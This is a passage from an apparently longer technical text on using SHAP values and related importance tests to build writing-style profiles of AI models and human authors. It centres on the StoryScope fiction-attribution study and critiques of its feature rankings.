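*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) shows that when a question is encoded as several columns, the signed sum of their SHAP values generally differs from the value the question would get as a single feature. This happens because Shapley's formula divides credit among players, and encoding turns one player into several, which can take credit from other features. Suppose a story's score rises by 0.6 only when the classifier has the column for flat escalation and both columns from a question about the narrator. Each column gets 0.2, so the narrator question gets 0.4 and escalation gets 0.2. If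 the two narrator columns are treated as one player, the narrator question and escalation get 0.3 each.

In a simulation with one categorical feature and three numerical ones, Amoukou and colleagues found that the sum often had the opposite sign from the correct value. To correct this, they treat a question's columns as a single player throughout the calculation. Filom and colleagues reach the same result with the Owen value, which first divides the credit among questions and then divides each question's share among its columns.

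Under the interventional definition, the simple sum is correct if the question does not interact with any other feature. StoryScope's trees can combine several questions, so the size of the error depends on how often they do.

### Reading the plots

A *single-text plot*, often called a waterfall or force plot, explains one score for one text. It starts at the average score, also called the base value, and adds one bar for each feature. Each bar points right if its feature raises the score and left if it lowers it. The last bar ends at the classifier's score for the text. In the worked example, the plot for Claude would start at 0, move 1.8 to the right for flat escalation and 0.8 for the epilogue, and end at 2.6.

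The bars usually appear in order of size, not in the order the classifier used the features. A bar's length is also not the effect the feature would have alone, since flat escalation without the epilogue would have added 2.0. The plot explains the classifier's score even when its answer is wrong. If the classifier attributed one of GPT's stories to Claude, the plot of Claude's score would still add up.

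A *beeswarm plot* shows SHAP values for many texts at once. Each row is a feature and each dot is one text. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots pile up where many texts have similar SHAP values. In the escalation row of a plot for Claude, stories with low ratings should appear to the right of zero and stories with high ratings to the left. If the colours are mixed along a row, the feature's effect depends on other features or does not simply rise or fall with its value.

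A beeswarm plot usually lists features from the largest average absolute SHAP value to the smallest. A bar chart shows only that average, so it hides the difference between a rare strong effect and a common weak one. A feature with a SHAP value of 1.0 in five texts out of 100 and 0 in the rest has an average absolute value of 0.05. So does a feature with a value of 0.05 or −0.05 in every text. On a beeswarm plot, the first appears as a cluster at zero with a few dots far to the right, and the second as two tight clusters close to zero. In a model of mortality risk, Lundberg and colleagues found long tails to the right for many medical tests, because abnormal results were rare but greatly raised the predicted risk for the people who had them.

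Dots of the same colour can also lie far apart, because a feature's effect depends on the other features. In the same mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A six-way classifier has one beeswarm plot for each source, and a habit is evidence for Claude only if its dots lie further to the right in Claude's plot than in the other five.

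## From SHAP values to a profile of each model

A profile is a short list of the habits that lead a classifier to attribute texts to one source. StoryScope's narrative classifier produces 5,748 SHAP values per story, or about 47 million for the 8,262 stories in its test set, so an analyst has to condense them before writing a profile.

### Averaging SHAP values over many texts

The usual summary is the *global importance* of a feature for a source:

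importance(feature, source) = average over all texts of |the feature's SHAP value for that source's score|

The absolute value matters because positive and negative SHAP values largely cancel when averaged. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of stories from six sources. Flat escalation adds 1.0 to Claude's score for each Claude story, and stronger escalation subtracts 0.2 for every other story. The signed average is (1.0 − 5 × 0.2) ÷ 6 = 0, which would make the feature look useless. The average absolute value is (1.0 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 6 = 0.33.

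However, taking absolute values removes the direction. Another source whose stories escalate unusually sharply could also have an importance of 0.33, so a bar chart would show equal bars for opposite habits.

*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) describes a rebuilt entry to the AuTexTification contest, where one task is to name which of six generators, labelled A to F, wrote a text. One feature was the root type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words. Its average absolute SHAP value was 0.027 for generators A to C and 0.026 for D to F. Absolute values don't show the direction of the effect, so the researchers correlated the feature's value in each text with its signed SHAP value. The correlation was +0.70 for A to C and −0.82 for D to F, meaning that a varied vocabulary raised the scores of A to C and lowered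 those of D to F.

This correlation can miss a feature that raises a score at both extremes, such as sentence length when both very short and very long sentences raise the score. It is therefore safer to also report how often each source shows the habit, as StoryScope's profiles do for some habits.

A small average is ambiguous too. Analysts often discard features with low global importance. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) finds that a low average does mean a feature has no effect on the model if the analyst first shuffles each column of the data separately and computes the SHAP values on the result. Shuffling creates combinations of features that no real text has, which exposes behaviour that the real texts never trigger. An average over the original texts doesn't guarantee this, so a habit missing from a profile may still affect the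 classifier's answers.

### How StoryScope selects its features

Russell and colleagues choose the core features, which separate human from AI stories, with the two-way classifier, and the fingerprint features, which point to one source, with the six-way classifier. The procedure tests whether a feature is important and whether it stays important when the stories change:

1. Draw prompts at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. Keep all the stories from a prompt together. On average, about 37% of the prompts are left out of a sample.
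2. Compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value, and repeat with new samples for 50 rounds.
3. Count a feature as important if its average is in the top quarter.
4. Give each feature a stability score for how consistent its importance is across the rounds, and drop the unstable ones.
5. Train a classifier on shuffled labels, so that any importance it gives a feature comes from chance. Require the real importance to exceed the 95th percentile of the chance values, with a p-value of at most 0.10.

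A core feature must also differ strongly between human and AI stories, and the difference must hold for all five models. A fingerprint feature must be important mainly for one source, and that source's stories must visibly differ from the others on it. The paper gives no formula for the stability score and no numerical cut-off for a fingerprint, although the team has released its code.

Some of these limits are loose for a set of 304 questions. A top-quarter rule always passes about 76 questions, however weak they are. If none of the 304 had any link to the source, about 30 would still have a p-value of 0.10 or lower by chance. A standard correction divides the p-value limit by the number of questions, which would lower it to 0.0003, and an analyst would need more than 3,000 shuffled trainings to measure a p-value that small.

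Chance is probably not the main weakness, though, because a useless feature would have to pass all the filters. The classifier learns from more than 50,000 stories, so even slight real differences should beat shuffled labels, and the size of the difference is a more demanding test. The published core features vary in how well they meet it. For features that a story either has or lacks, the smallest gap between human and AI stories is 21 percentage points. For features rated from 1 to 5, the smallest gap is 0.23, only 6% of the scale's range.

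The ranking of the core features has a similar problem:

core score = average SHAP value × stability score × (1 + |human–AI gap|)

If the gap enters this formula in the units the paper reports, a difference of 0.65 on a five-point scale, which is only 16% of the scale, multiplies the score by 1.65, while a difference of 42 percentage points multiplies it by 1.42. In that case, the order of the list depends partly on how each question was worded.

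The 50 rounds also draw from one collection of prompts and one version of each model. They show that a feature would probably stay important for similar stories from the same models, but they don't test whether it would stay important for later versions.

### Habits that all five models share

The 30 core features make up a common profile of AI fiction. Some of the largest differences are below, with the AI figures averaged over the five models.

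| Habit | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion conveyed mostly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion conveyed mostly by naming it | 29% | 8% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Smell is a prominent sense | 57% | 82% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice decides the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Other works mentioned by name | 47% | 24% |
| Morally ambiguous protagonist | 59% | 38% |

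The prompts stated the themes, which may explain part of the difference in the narrator's comments, but the difference in how stories convey emotion is harder to attribute to the prompts.

Russell and colleagues also placed every story in a space with one dimension per encoded answer and found the centre of each source's stories. On average, the human centre was 1.6 times as far from the models' centres as the models' centres were from each other. Even the model closest to the human centre was farther from it (6.2) than any two models were from each other (at most 6.0).

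### Habits that point to one source

The number of fingerprints varies widely between sources, and ranking the sources by it gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the narrative classifier's F1 scores, which range from 0.89 for human authors to 0.55 for Kimi. The uniqueness ratio in the table is a feature's importance for its source divided by its importance for the next source.

| Source | Fingerprints | Most distinctive feature | Uniqueness ratio |
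|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 32 | Whether dialogue introduces the main character | 21.4 |
| Claude | 26 | How strongly events escalate | 22.4 |
| GPT | 11 | Whether gossip and rumour matter to the plot | 22.1 |
| Gemini | 11 | Whether the protagonist's social world expands | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | How visible the narrator is | 4.1 |
| Kimi | 3 | Whether action introduces the main character | 3.7 |

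GPT and Gemini have 11 fingerprints each, but GPT's best one is far more specific, which may help explain why the classifier identifies GPT more reliably. Across all sources, the counts add up to 90, although there are only 75 fingerprint features, because different answers to the same question can be fingerprints of two sources. For example, the question about how a story introduces its main character provides a fingerprint for both human authors and Kimi.

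A feature with a higher ratio can be less important. Escalation has an importance of 0.402 for Claude's score and a ratio of 22.4, so its importance for the next source is about 0.018. The variety of event types is more important for Claude, at 0.491, but its ratio is 10.7 because it has more effect on another source's score.

The fingerprint list doesn't show whether an answer is more or less common in a source's stories, so some entries are easy to misread. For example, one of the leading human fingerprints is "no direct address", meaning the narrator never speaks to the reader. But human stories address the reader more often than AI stories do, scoring 0.28 against 0.07 on a scale from 0 (never) to 2 (frequently). "No direct address" is probably a human fingerprint because it is less common in human stories.

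The profiles below therefore combine the fingerprints with the rates and comparisons that Russell and colleagues report.

**Claude** (Sonnet 4.6) writes with restraint. Besides flat escalation and epilogues, its stories have the most uniform narrative voice of any source, and it avoids dream sequences. Of its stories, 62% honour and extend literary tradition instead of challenging it, compared with 39% to 56% for the other sources.

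Claude is the easiest model to identify, but it wrote the fewest of the rarest stories in the test set. Russell and colleagues measured how rare a story is by its average distance from the 25 stories most similar to it. Of the 827 rarest stories, roughly the top tenth, humans wrote 340, Kimi 135, DeepSeek 127, Gemini 88, GPT 71 and Claude 66. Claude's low count fits a model that consistently repeats the same habits. Kimi has few habits of its own, but it wrote more of the rarest stories than any other model.

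**GPT** (5.4) writes about communities. Gossip or rumour drives the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Its narrators tend to look back on events from years or decades earlier, and it often leaves reconciliations ambiguous. It subverts the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models.

**Gemini 3 Flash** has the bleakest settings and the tidiest endings, with a long winding-down after the climax. The label "bleak and oppressive" applies to 88% of its stories, but the profile doesn't give the rates for other sources, so this figure is hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash also did the labeling, both for its own stories and for those from every other source.

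**DeepSeek** (V3.2) gives crucial context early, while other sources hold it back. One of its fingerprints is the answer that backstory is "evenly interleaved" through the story. If DeepSeek puts its background at the start, this is probably another answer that matters because it is less common for DeepSeek than for other sources.

**Kimi** (K2.5) has almost no markers. Its fingerprints concern whether the story introduces the main character through action, whether it opens in the middle of events, and whether it labels characters' traits explicitly. The last has a uniqueness ratio of only 2.0.

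### What a habit reveals about one story

These profiles compare rates. More than a third of GPT's stories do not rely on gossip, and about half of everyone else's do. If all six sources are equally likely, the probability that GPT wrote a story is 17% before anyone reads it. For a story with prominent gossip, it rises to between 19% and 23%, depending on where the other sources fall between 44% and 55%:

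p(GPT) = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 5 × 0.55) = 0.19, or 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 5 × 0.44) = 0.23

The probability that GPT wrote a story falls to between 11% and 14% if the story has no gossip. The presence of gossip is almost no evidence of whether GPT wrote it.

A classifier does better by combining many weak clues, but it needs a lot of them. Suppose ten independent habits each appeared in 64% of GPT's stories and 50% of every other source's. A story with all ten would have a 70% probability of being GPT's, but a typical GPT story would have only six or seven, giving it a probability of 19% or 30%. Real habits also overlap, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent clues. Strong and unusually specific habits help more, and Claude's flat escalation is probably the best example.

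### How the list of candidates shapes a profile

A model's profile can change even if its writing doesn't, because the uniqueness ratio compares each source with the closest other source. If an analyst added a second Claude version whose events escalated as little as Claude Sonnet 4.6's, escalation would matter for both versions' scores. The ratio of 22.4 would then fall towards 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would lose its most distinctive fingerprint.

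Removing one candidate can give another a new fingerprint. GPT's stories have large casts whose social networks match human levels, which separates GPT from the other four models but not from human authors. If human authors were removed from the list, this habit could become a fingerprint of GPT. Similarly, removing Gemini and DeepSeek might give Kimi more than three fingerprints, because it may share some habits with them.

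The human total of 32 also depends on which other authors are in the list. The human authors are compared with five models that resemble one another, so any habit the models share can make the human stories stand out. One AI model among five very different human authors might stand out for the same reason.

Nobody has rerun StoryScope's selection with a different list of candidates, so the size of these changes is unknown. A profile should at least name the candidates that were compared. The evidence supports saying that Claude's events escalate less than those of the five other sources, but not that Claude writes flat plots.

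### Profiles built from words

Word-level profiles have the same weaknesses, and topic adds another. *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (Najjar, Ashqar and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most important words for each of six sources: ChatGPT, Bard, Claude, LLaMA, Perplexity and human students. It uses LIME instead of SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, for example by removing words, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. Unlike SHAP values, LIME's weights need not add up to the difference between the text's score and the average score.

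The data, collected in November 2023, were 300 student essays and 300 essays from the models about car-free cities and the American Electoral College. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished the six sources with 97% accuracy.

| Source | Some of its most important words |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | good, find, embrace, trust, citizen, urban |
| Bard | focus, transportation, vote, car, ensure, system |
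| Claude | city, national, vote, thank, sincerely, please |
| LLaMA | election, process, equal, voice, ensure, sincerely |
| Perplexity | reduce, system, ensure, drive, Senator, dear |
| Human | do, thing, much, say, get, go |

Najjar and colleagues suggest that such lists could become detailed profiles for detecting plagiarism, but most of the model lists would be of little use on another subject. *Car*, *vote* and *election* come from the essay questions, and *dear*, *Senator* and *sincerely* are conventions of a letter to a politician. *Ensure* appears for three of the five models, so it doesn't distinguish any one of them. The human list is more general, with plain verbs and vague nouns that could appear in an essay on any subject.

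Before training, the team also removed punctuation and the small grammatical words that stylometry has relied on since the Federalist Papers.

The test set was small too, with 120 essays. A neural network that the team also tried identified 12.5% of Claude's essays, or one in eight. If the test set had only eight Claude essays, each accounted for 12.5 percentage points of recall, and a different random split could have changed the results considerably.

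*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a newer word-level study, does use SHAP. Models in the study imitated people's product reviews. The lists of the 20 most important words and word pairs overlapped heavily across six models and human writers. *Compared* ranked first for Grok 4.1 Fast and twentieth for Gemini 3 Pro and was on no other list, but few words were that specific to one or two models.

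The combined ranking for all seven sources also lists six contractions twice, including *I've*, *it's* and *don't*. The most likely explanation is that the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters, and so counted *I've* as two different words. If so, some of the most important words in the ranking partly reflect the type of apostrophe used, which a word processor can change automatically.

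## Testing whether the feature rankings are right

The duplicated contractions show that a feature can rank highly for reasons that have little to do with style. A high ranking can support three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the classifier's score depends on the feature's value. The second is that the classifier would be less accurate without the feature. The third is that the feature is a real habit of the language model and would also appear in texts that someone else collected and processed.

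SHAP values support only the weakest claim, because they divide the classifier's score among the features, and that score may rest on a flaw in the data. SHAP can trace a prediction only to Gemini's answers about the story, which can be wrong, although Russell and colleagues write that it lets them trace every prediction back to "specific narrative decisions".

### Double spaces and missing full stops

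Przystalski and colleagues computed SHAP values for the boosted trees that distinguished Wikipedia from six models. They averaged the values over ten classifiers, each trained on a different nine-tenths of the subjects. The ten most important features in the seven-way test were:

- **StyloMetrix features, in order:** types of function word, words in narrative sentences, the type-token ratio of dictionary forms, a statistic about noun phrases, fronting (moving part of a sentence to its start), the difference between the number of words and the number of sentences, full stops, all punctuation, commas, and numerals.
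- **Frequency features:** redundant whitespace, nouns, prepositions, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, determiners, a noun followed by whitespace, and the words *despite* and *and*.

The whitespace came from Llama 2, whose texts had double spaces between words or a space at the beginning. For tests on pairs of sources, Przystalski and colleagues removed all 83 features that contained whitespace. Without them, the classifier told Llama 2 from Orca 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the seven-way test, which kept them, it attributed only 1.1% of Llama 2's texts to Orca and 1.4% of Orca's to Llama 2. Choosing among seven sources is normally harder than choosing between two, so the likely explanation is that the classifier relied on the spaces, which would disappear in a word processor.

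The role of full stops is less clear. Przystalski and colleagues suggest that they matter because models tend to stop mid-sentence, which leaves the text without its last full stop. Stopping mid-sentence could also affect the difference between the word and sentence counts. If so, two of the top ten StyloMetrix features partly measure whether the output ended mid-sentence.

For detection, they published SHAP results only for Wikipedia and GPT-4, because GPT-4 was the hardest model to detect. Wikipedia's texts contained more names and dates. GPT-4 overused *significant*, *notable* and *despite*, and its rates of grammatical sequences varied little from text to text, while Wikipedia's varied widely. Many people wrote the Wikipedia articles, so this contrast may partly reflect the number of authors.

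The GPT models had no single feature with a very large SHAP value, whereas other models had a few strong ones. A profile with a few strong features is not necessarily more trustworthy than one with many weaker features, since Llama 2's most obvious feature was its spacing.

For the subject "The Swarbriggs", the classifier attributed the Wikipedia text correctly, but it attributed GPT-4's text to Wikipedia and Llama 2's text to Orca. The published SHAP plots for these texts average each feature's values over the seven sources, so they can't show why Orca scored higher than Llama 2 on Llama 2's text. The researchers also highlighted the important features in the texts, but highlighting can't show that something is missing, such as double spaces, even when its absence affects the score.

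Przystalski and colleagues note that their explanations are stable across the ten training sets. That rules out an accident of one split, but not a formatting artefact such as the double spaces in Llama 2's texts, which were present in every split. They leave testing whether different methods and classifiers give consistent explanations to future work, but their own decision trees allow a rough comparison. The four most important features in the trees were comparative adjectives, types of function word, fronting and the type-token ratio of dictionary forms, and all but the first are also in the StyloMetrix top ten.

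### What the narrative classifier can do without

Retraining a classifier without a feature tests whether its performance depends on that feature. Russell and colleagues retrained classifiers without whole dimensions of StoryScope's narrative questions, and also trained classifiers on one dimension at a time. With all nine dimensions, macro-F1 was 68.4% for six-way attribution and 93.2% for detection.

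| Dimension | Attribution, this dimension alone | Points lost without it | Detection, this dimension alone | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 46.0% | 2.1 | 80.2% | 1.2 |
| Situatedness | 41.3% | 2.3 | 77.3% | 0.8 |
| Plot | 40.5% | 0.9 | 74.5% | 0.4 |
| Setting | 38.4% | 1.7 | 70.6% | 0.4 |
| Social networks | 38.3% | 0.6 | 67.9% | 0.2 |
| Temporal structure | 37.7% | 3.1 | 62.0% | 0.2 |
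| Events | 37.4% | 1.0 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Revelation | 33.2% | 0.7 | 67.2% | −0.3 |
| Perspective | 32.3% | 1.2 | 71.3% | 0.6 |

No dimension is enough alone, but the classifier still works without any one of them. The nine losses in attribution from removing one dimension at a time add up to 13.6 points, about a quarter of the full classifier's 51.7-point lead over guessing. Most of the evidence must therefore appear in more than one dimension. Russell and colleagues expected this, because AI stories tend to combine linear plots, tight chains of cause and effect, explicit themes and less varied characters.

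The two kinds of test also rank the dimensions differently. Temporal structure ranks sixth of nine when used alone, but removing it hurts detection the most, presumably because the other dimensions can replace less of what it contributes. Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean nothing, since detection improved slightly when the questions about revelation were removed.

Claude's two most important fingerprint features, the strength of escalation and the variety of event types, are both in the events dimension. Yet removing all the questions about events lowered macro-F1 by only 1.0 point. Macro-F1 is the average over six sources, so even if the whole loss fell on Claude, its F1 would drop by about six points, from 0.77 to 0.71, and it would still be the second or third easiest source to identify. The classifier evidently relies heavily on flat escalation, but it could recognise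 most of Claude's stories without it.

### Comparing ways to measure importance

Permutation importance measures the accuracy lost when an analyst shuffles a feature's values among the texts. The analyst can shuffle the test texts, or shuffle the training texts and retrain the classifier, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose that two features always have the same value and that a classifier with 90% accuracy uses only one of them. Shuffling that feature in the test texts makes accuracy fall sharply, but a classifier retrained on the shuffled training texts uses the other feature and stays at 90%. Shuffling without retraining therefore tests whether a trained classifier uses a feature, while shuffling with retraining tests whether the classifier could do as well without it.

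Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 style features to detect AI-written text in a set of 4,998 human texts and 39,916 texts from eight open models. The set included encyclopaedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and converts the total into a probability. After putting the features on a common scale, they compared the size of each feature's coefficient with the accuracy lost when they shuffled that feature and retrained the model.

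Accuracy on all the texts together was 91.7%. Lexical diversity (the type-token ratio), word entropy and burstiness ranked highest both by coefficient size and by how much accuracy fell when each feature was shuffled. Burstiness is the standard deviation of the word counts in a text divided by their average, so it is high when a few words dominate. Several other features had fairly large coefficients, but shuffling them reduced accuracy only slightly. This can happen when features overlap. If two features rise and fall together, a classifier might multiply one by 3 and the other by −2.9, so their effects would nearly cancel.

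Shan and colleagues then measured permutation importance, without the coefficients, in 14 conditions: all the texts, each of the five kinds of writing, and each of the eight models. They scored each feature's stability as its average importance divided by the standard deviation across conditions. Entropy and lexical diversity scored highest. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 conditions and entropy in 12. Burstiness, which ranked third on all the texts together, was much less consistent.

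The top features still changed considerably with the texts. The table also includes two commercial models that the researchers tested separately.

| Texts compared with human writing | Accuracy | Three most important features |
|---|---|---|
| All eight open models, all genres | 91.7% | Lexical diversity, entropy, burstiness |
| Reddit answers only | 92.7% | Lexical density, lexical diversity, burstiness |
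| Reddit stories only | 95.8% | Lexical diversity, burstiness, share of consonants |
| GPT-OSS 120B only | 79.5% | Burstiness, entropy, word count |
| Gemini 3 Flash only | 82.1% | Lexical diversity, share of consonants, burstiness |
| GPT-5.4 mini only | 78.6% | Share of consonants, Gunning Fog readability, share of vowels |

Across the 14 conditions, the median correlation between pairs of feature rankings was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The lowest was −0.55, between GPT-OSS 120B and the scientific abstracts. A ranking from one genre or model is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking for another.

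Both leading features depend on text length, so Shan and colleagues checked whether length explained the result. Removing the word and sentence counts lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%. They also sorted the texts into four groups by length and trained a classifier on each, and lexical diversity ranked first in all four. They still describe their findings as associations, because a predictive feature may only accompany an unmeasured difference. The findings also concern detection, and a feature that separates every model from human writers may do little to tell the models apart. Features whose importance varies by model may be more useful for attribution.

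*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* compared SHAP with feature removal and shuffling on AuTexTification's attribution task. The six generators were three sizes of the open model BLOOM and three older OpenAI models. A random forest received grammatical and stylistic measurements and the probabilities from a neural network trained on how predictable each word was. The table shows the macro-F1 lost through removal and shuffling, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not retrain the classifier for the shuffling test.

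| Feature group | Removed and retrained, English | Removed and retrained, Spanish | Shuffled, English | Shuffled, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network's probabilities | – | – | 0.269 | 0.178 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Original grammatical features | – | – | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Readability | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Sentence structure | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
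| Punctuation | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

SHAP ranked the feature groups in broadly the same order, with the probabilities far ahead and lexical diversity the strongest of the added style groups. But shuffling lexical diversity reduced performance about three times as much as removing it and retraining. The finished classifier relied on lexical diversity, while one retrained without it could recover about two-thirds of the loss from the other features.

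Even the drop in score after removing features is hard to interpret. Adding all 26 new style features to the original system raised its attribution score by only 0.008 in English and 0.010 in Spanish, less than the usual variation between training runs. The researchers also tried to replicate an earlier system but could not reproduce its published scores exactly. For Spanish attribution with one version of that system, the published macro-F1 was 0.620, while the released code gave 0.534 and the researchers' own reconstruction gave 0.592. Two of the Spanish language models used in the original were no longer available, and the data split described in the paper differed from the one in the code. The effect of a single feature group is much smaller than these differences in score, so a ranking should come from several runs of one fixed system.

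SHAP and removal tests can also rank features differently. Zhang and Xie (2025), in *Multi-Hierarchical Feature Detection for Large Language Model Generated Text*, built a detector from semantic, statistical and syntactic features. In a sample of 400 texts, SHAP gave 44% of the credit to the semantic features, 36% to the statistical and 20% to the syntactic. Before a final weighting step, accuracy was 88.9% with all three, 82.1% without the semantic features, 87.2% without the statistical and 86.4% without the syntactic. The syntactic features thus received little more than half the credit of the statistical ones, but removing them lowered accuracy at least as much. The gap between those two removals is within the margins of error, however. Zhang and Xie warn that their SHAP values show the model's internal weights, not verified facts about language, and that no human expert checked them.

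Agreement between these measures is useful, but they all examine classifiers trained and tested on the same collection, so Llama 2's double spaces would probably pass all of them.

### Objections from theory

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values generally fail to serve their purpose, even when the data are clean. Their mathematical properties may not match what people want from an explanation, and the explanations also fall short when judged by established accounts of what people expect. The paper advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

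Later papers made the objection more exact by defining relevance. Some sets of features are enough to guarantee the classifier's answer, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest such sets. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and that a relevant one can have a value of zero.

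A small invented classifier shows the first problem. It labels a story "Claude" if the story has an epilogue, lacks gossip, or both. When a story has both an epilogue and gossip, the epilogue alone guarantees the label, so the gossip is irrelevant. If each habit independently appears in half of all stories, the classifier labels three-quarters of them "Claude", for an average score of 0.75. Knowing that a story has an epilogue raises the average to 1, while knowing only that it has gossip lowers it to 0.5.

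| Order in which the features join | Added by the epilogue | Added by gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Epilogue, then gossip | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gossip, then epilogue | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.375 | −0.125 |

Gossip gets a value of −0.125, which comes entirely from the order in which gossip is added before the epilogue. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the fault to cases like this. The paper argues that an explanation should not count every set of features, even though game theory treats every group of players as a legitimate team.

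The opposite problem needs three features. Suppose that a classifier treats an epilogue as evidence for Claude in stories with flat escalation and against Claude in the rest:

- If escalation is flat, it answers "Claude" when the story has an epilogue or has no dream scenes.
- If escalation is not flat, it answers "Claude" only when the story has neither an epilogue nor dream scenes.

In one example, a story has flat escalation, an epilogue and no dream scenes. Flat escalation and the epilogue together guarantee the classifier's answer, but neither does so alone, so the epilogue is relevant. But if the three features are independent and each appears in half of all stories, the SHAP values are 0.375 for flat escalation, 0.125 for the lack of dream scenes and 0 for the epilogue. The epilogue gets 0 because it makes the answer more likely in some stories and less likely in others, and these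 effects cancel.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one. The paper concludes that such rankings can lead people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction.

These proofs are correct about their definition of relevance, but a defender can reply that SHAP measures something else. In the first example, gossip counts against Claude in an average story, so a negative value reasonably describes how this story compares with the average. It misleads only someone who wants to know what the answer depended on in this story. Chen and colleagues defended Shapley values on similar grounds in the debate over unknown features.

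The reply does not justify a profile that presents SHAP values as the reasons for an attribution. A publisher who asks why the classifier named Claude will probably take the list of features to mean that the answer would change without them, and SHAP does not establish that. How often serious errors occur in large sets of boosted trees is a separate question, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of the affected functions to further research. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes an alternative measure that gives no credit to irrelevant features. It predicts that the measure will be efficient to compute in some settings, such as single decision trees, but StoryScope's classifier has thousands of trees.

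### Tests an analyst can run

The easiest check is the comparison with shuffled labels that Russell and colleagues used to select StoryScope's features. It can't expose artefacts, though. Llama 2's double spaces, for example, correlate with the label "Llama 2", so they would easily pass.

Retraining without a feature is more informative, but the analyst should also remove its close substitutes. If the analyst removes only the question about flashbacks, the classifier can still use the question about jumps in time, so a small drop in performance would be weak evidence of whether it needs information about chronology.

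The most direct test is to change a feature in the text and score the text again. This can reveal effects that SHAP values don't show. In the earlier em-dash example, a text with the average rate of dashes has a SHAP value of zero for them, but deleting them would lower its score by 0.8.

For StoryScope, an analyst could take GPT stories that end without an epilogue, add a short one to each, have Gemini answer all the questions again and see whether the score for Claude rises. A second copy of each story would need an equally long addition in the middle, because extra length alone could change the answers. The edit would also have to leave the rest of the story unchanged, which is easier when editing double spaces than when editing how the story escalates.

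| Test | What it can show | Attribution studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and retrain | Whether a feature's importance exceeds chance | Russell and colleagues |
| Remove features and retrain | Whether the classifier needs them | Russell and colleagues, by dimension; *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, by feature group; Sun and colleagues, for formatting, punctuation and word order; Lu and colleagues, by type of style feature |
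| Shuffle features without retraining | Whether the finished classifier depends on them | *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, by feature group |
| Change one feature in the text and score it again | Whether a real edit changes the answer | None of these |

Voznyuk and Grabovoy came closest to the last test when they rewrapped the lines of scientific abstracts without changing a word, but their classifiers only detected machine text. Russell and colleagues scored edited stories, but also only to detect machine text, and the edits changed many features of the prose at once.

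Even a successful edit would show only that the classifier responds to the feature. To show that Claude habitually writes flat escalation, someone would need to collect new stories from the same version of the model with different prompts, and have readers who did not build the classifier judge the escalation. The closest existing check is Payam's recoding, which often disagreed with Gemini's answers.

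## New versions of a known model family

Russell and colleagues trained StoryScope's classifier on stories by GPT-5.4, and by the end of September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.1. Any attribution classifier used on a new manuscript similarly has examples from the model family but none from the new version, so its prediction depends on how much of the family's style carries over from one release to the next.

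### What an update changes

A new version can be trained on different pretraining text, example answers and judgements about which answers people prefer, and any of these can shift a model's style. Developers also correct habits on purpose, as OpenAI did with the em dash. They can change a chatbot's writing without releasing a new model, by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions that come before every request.

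A writing habit that barely changes between versions in one model family can change a lot in another. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compares essays that six models wrote for a 2024 dataset with essays that six mostly newer models wrote to the same prompts. In essays on health misinformation, the rate of contractions such as *don't* rose from 2.6 per 1,000 words for the Claude Haiku in the 2024 set to 30.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1.1 for GPT-4o to 1.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. The share of essays that opened with a safety disclaimer rose in the Claude family, reaching 46% for Haiku 4.5, and fell sharply in the GPT family, to 0.2% for GPT-5.4 mini.

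Rudnicka and Juzek also reduced the rates of 150 common words to a few axes, each a weighted mix of the rates. The main axis accounted for 37.6% of the variation between texts and corresponded to the year. All six models in the 2024 set were on the side associated with words such as *individuals*, *significant* and *promote*. Five of the six in the newer set were on the other side, associated with *because*, *truth*, *real* and *not*. The exception, Mistral Nemo, came out in mid-2024, so release date predicted a model's position better than its family did. The texts cover only one subject, and some of the newer models are small versions, so size may explain part of the result. Rudnicka and Juzek suggest that companies may buy training text from the same suppliers, which would shift their models' styles together, but they did not test this.

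### Why old examples mislead a classifier

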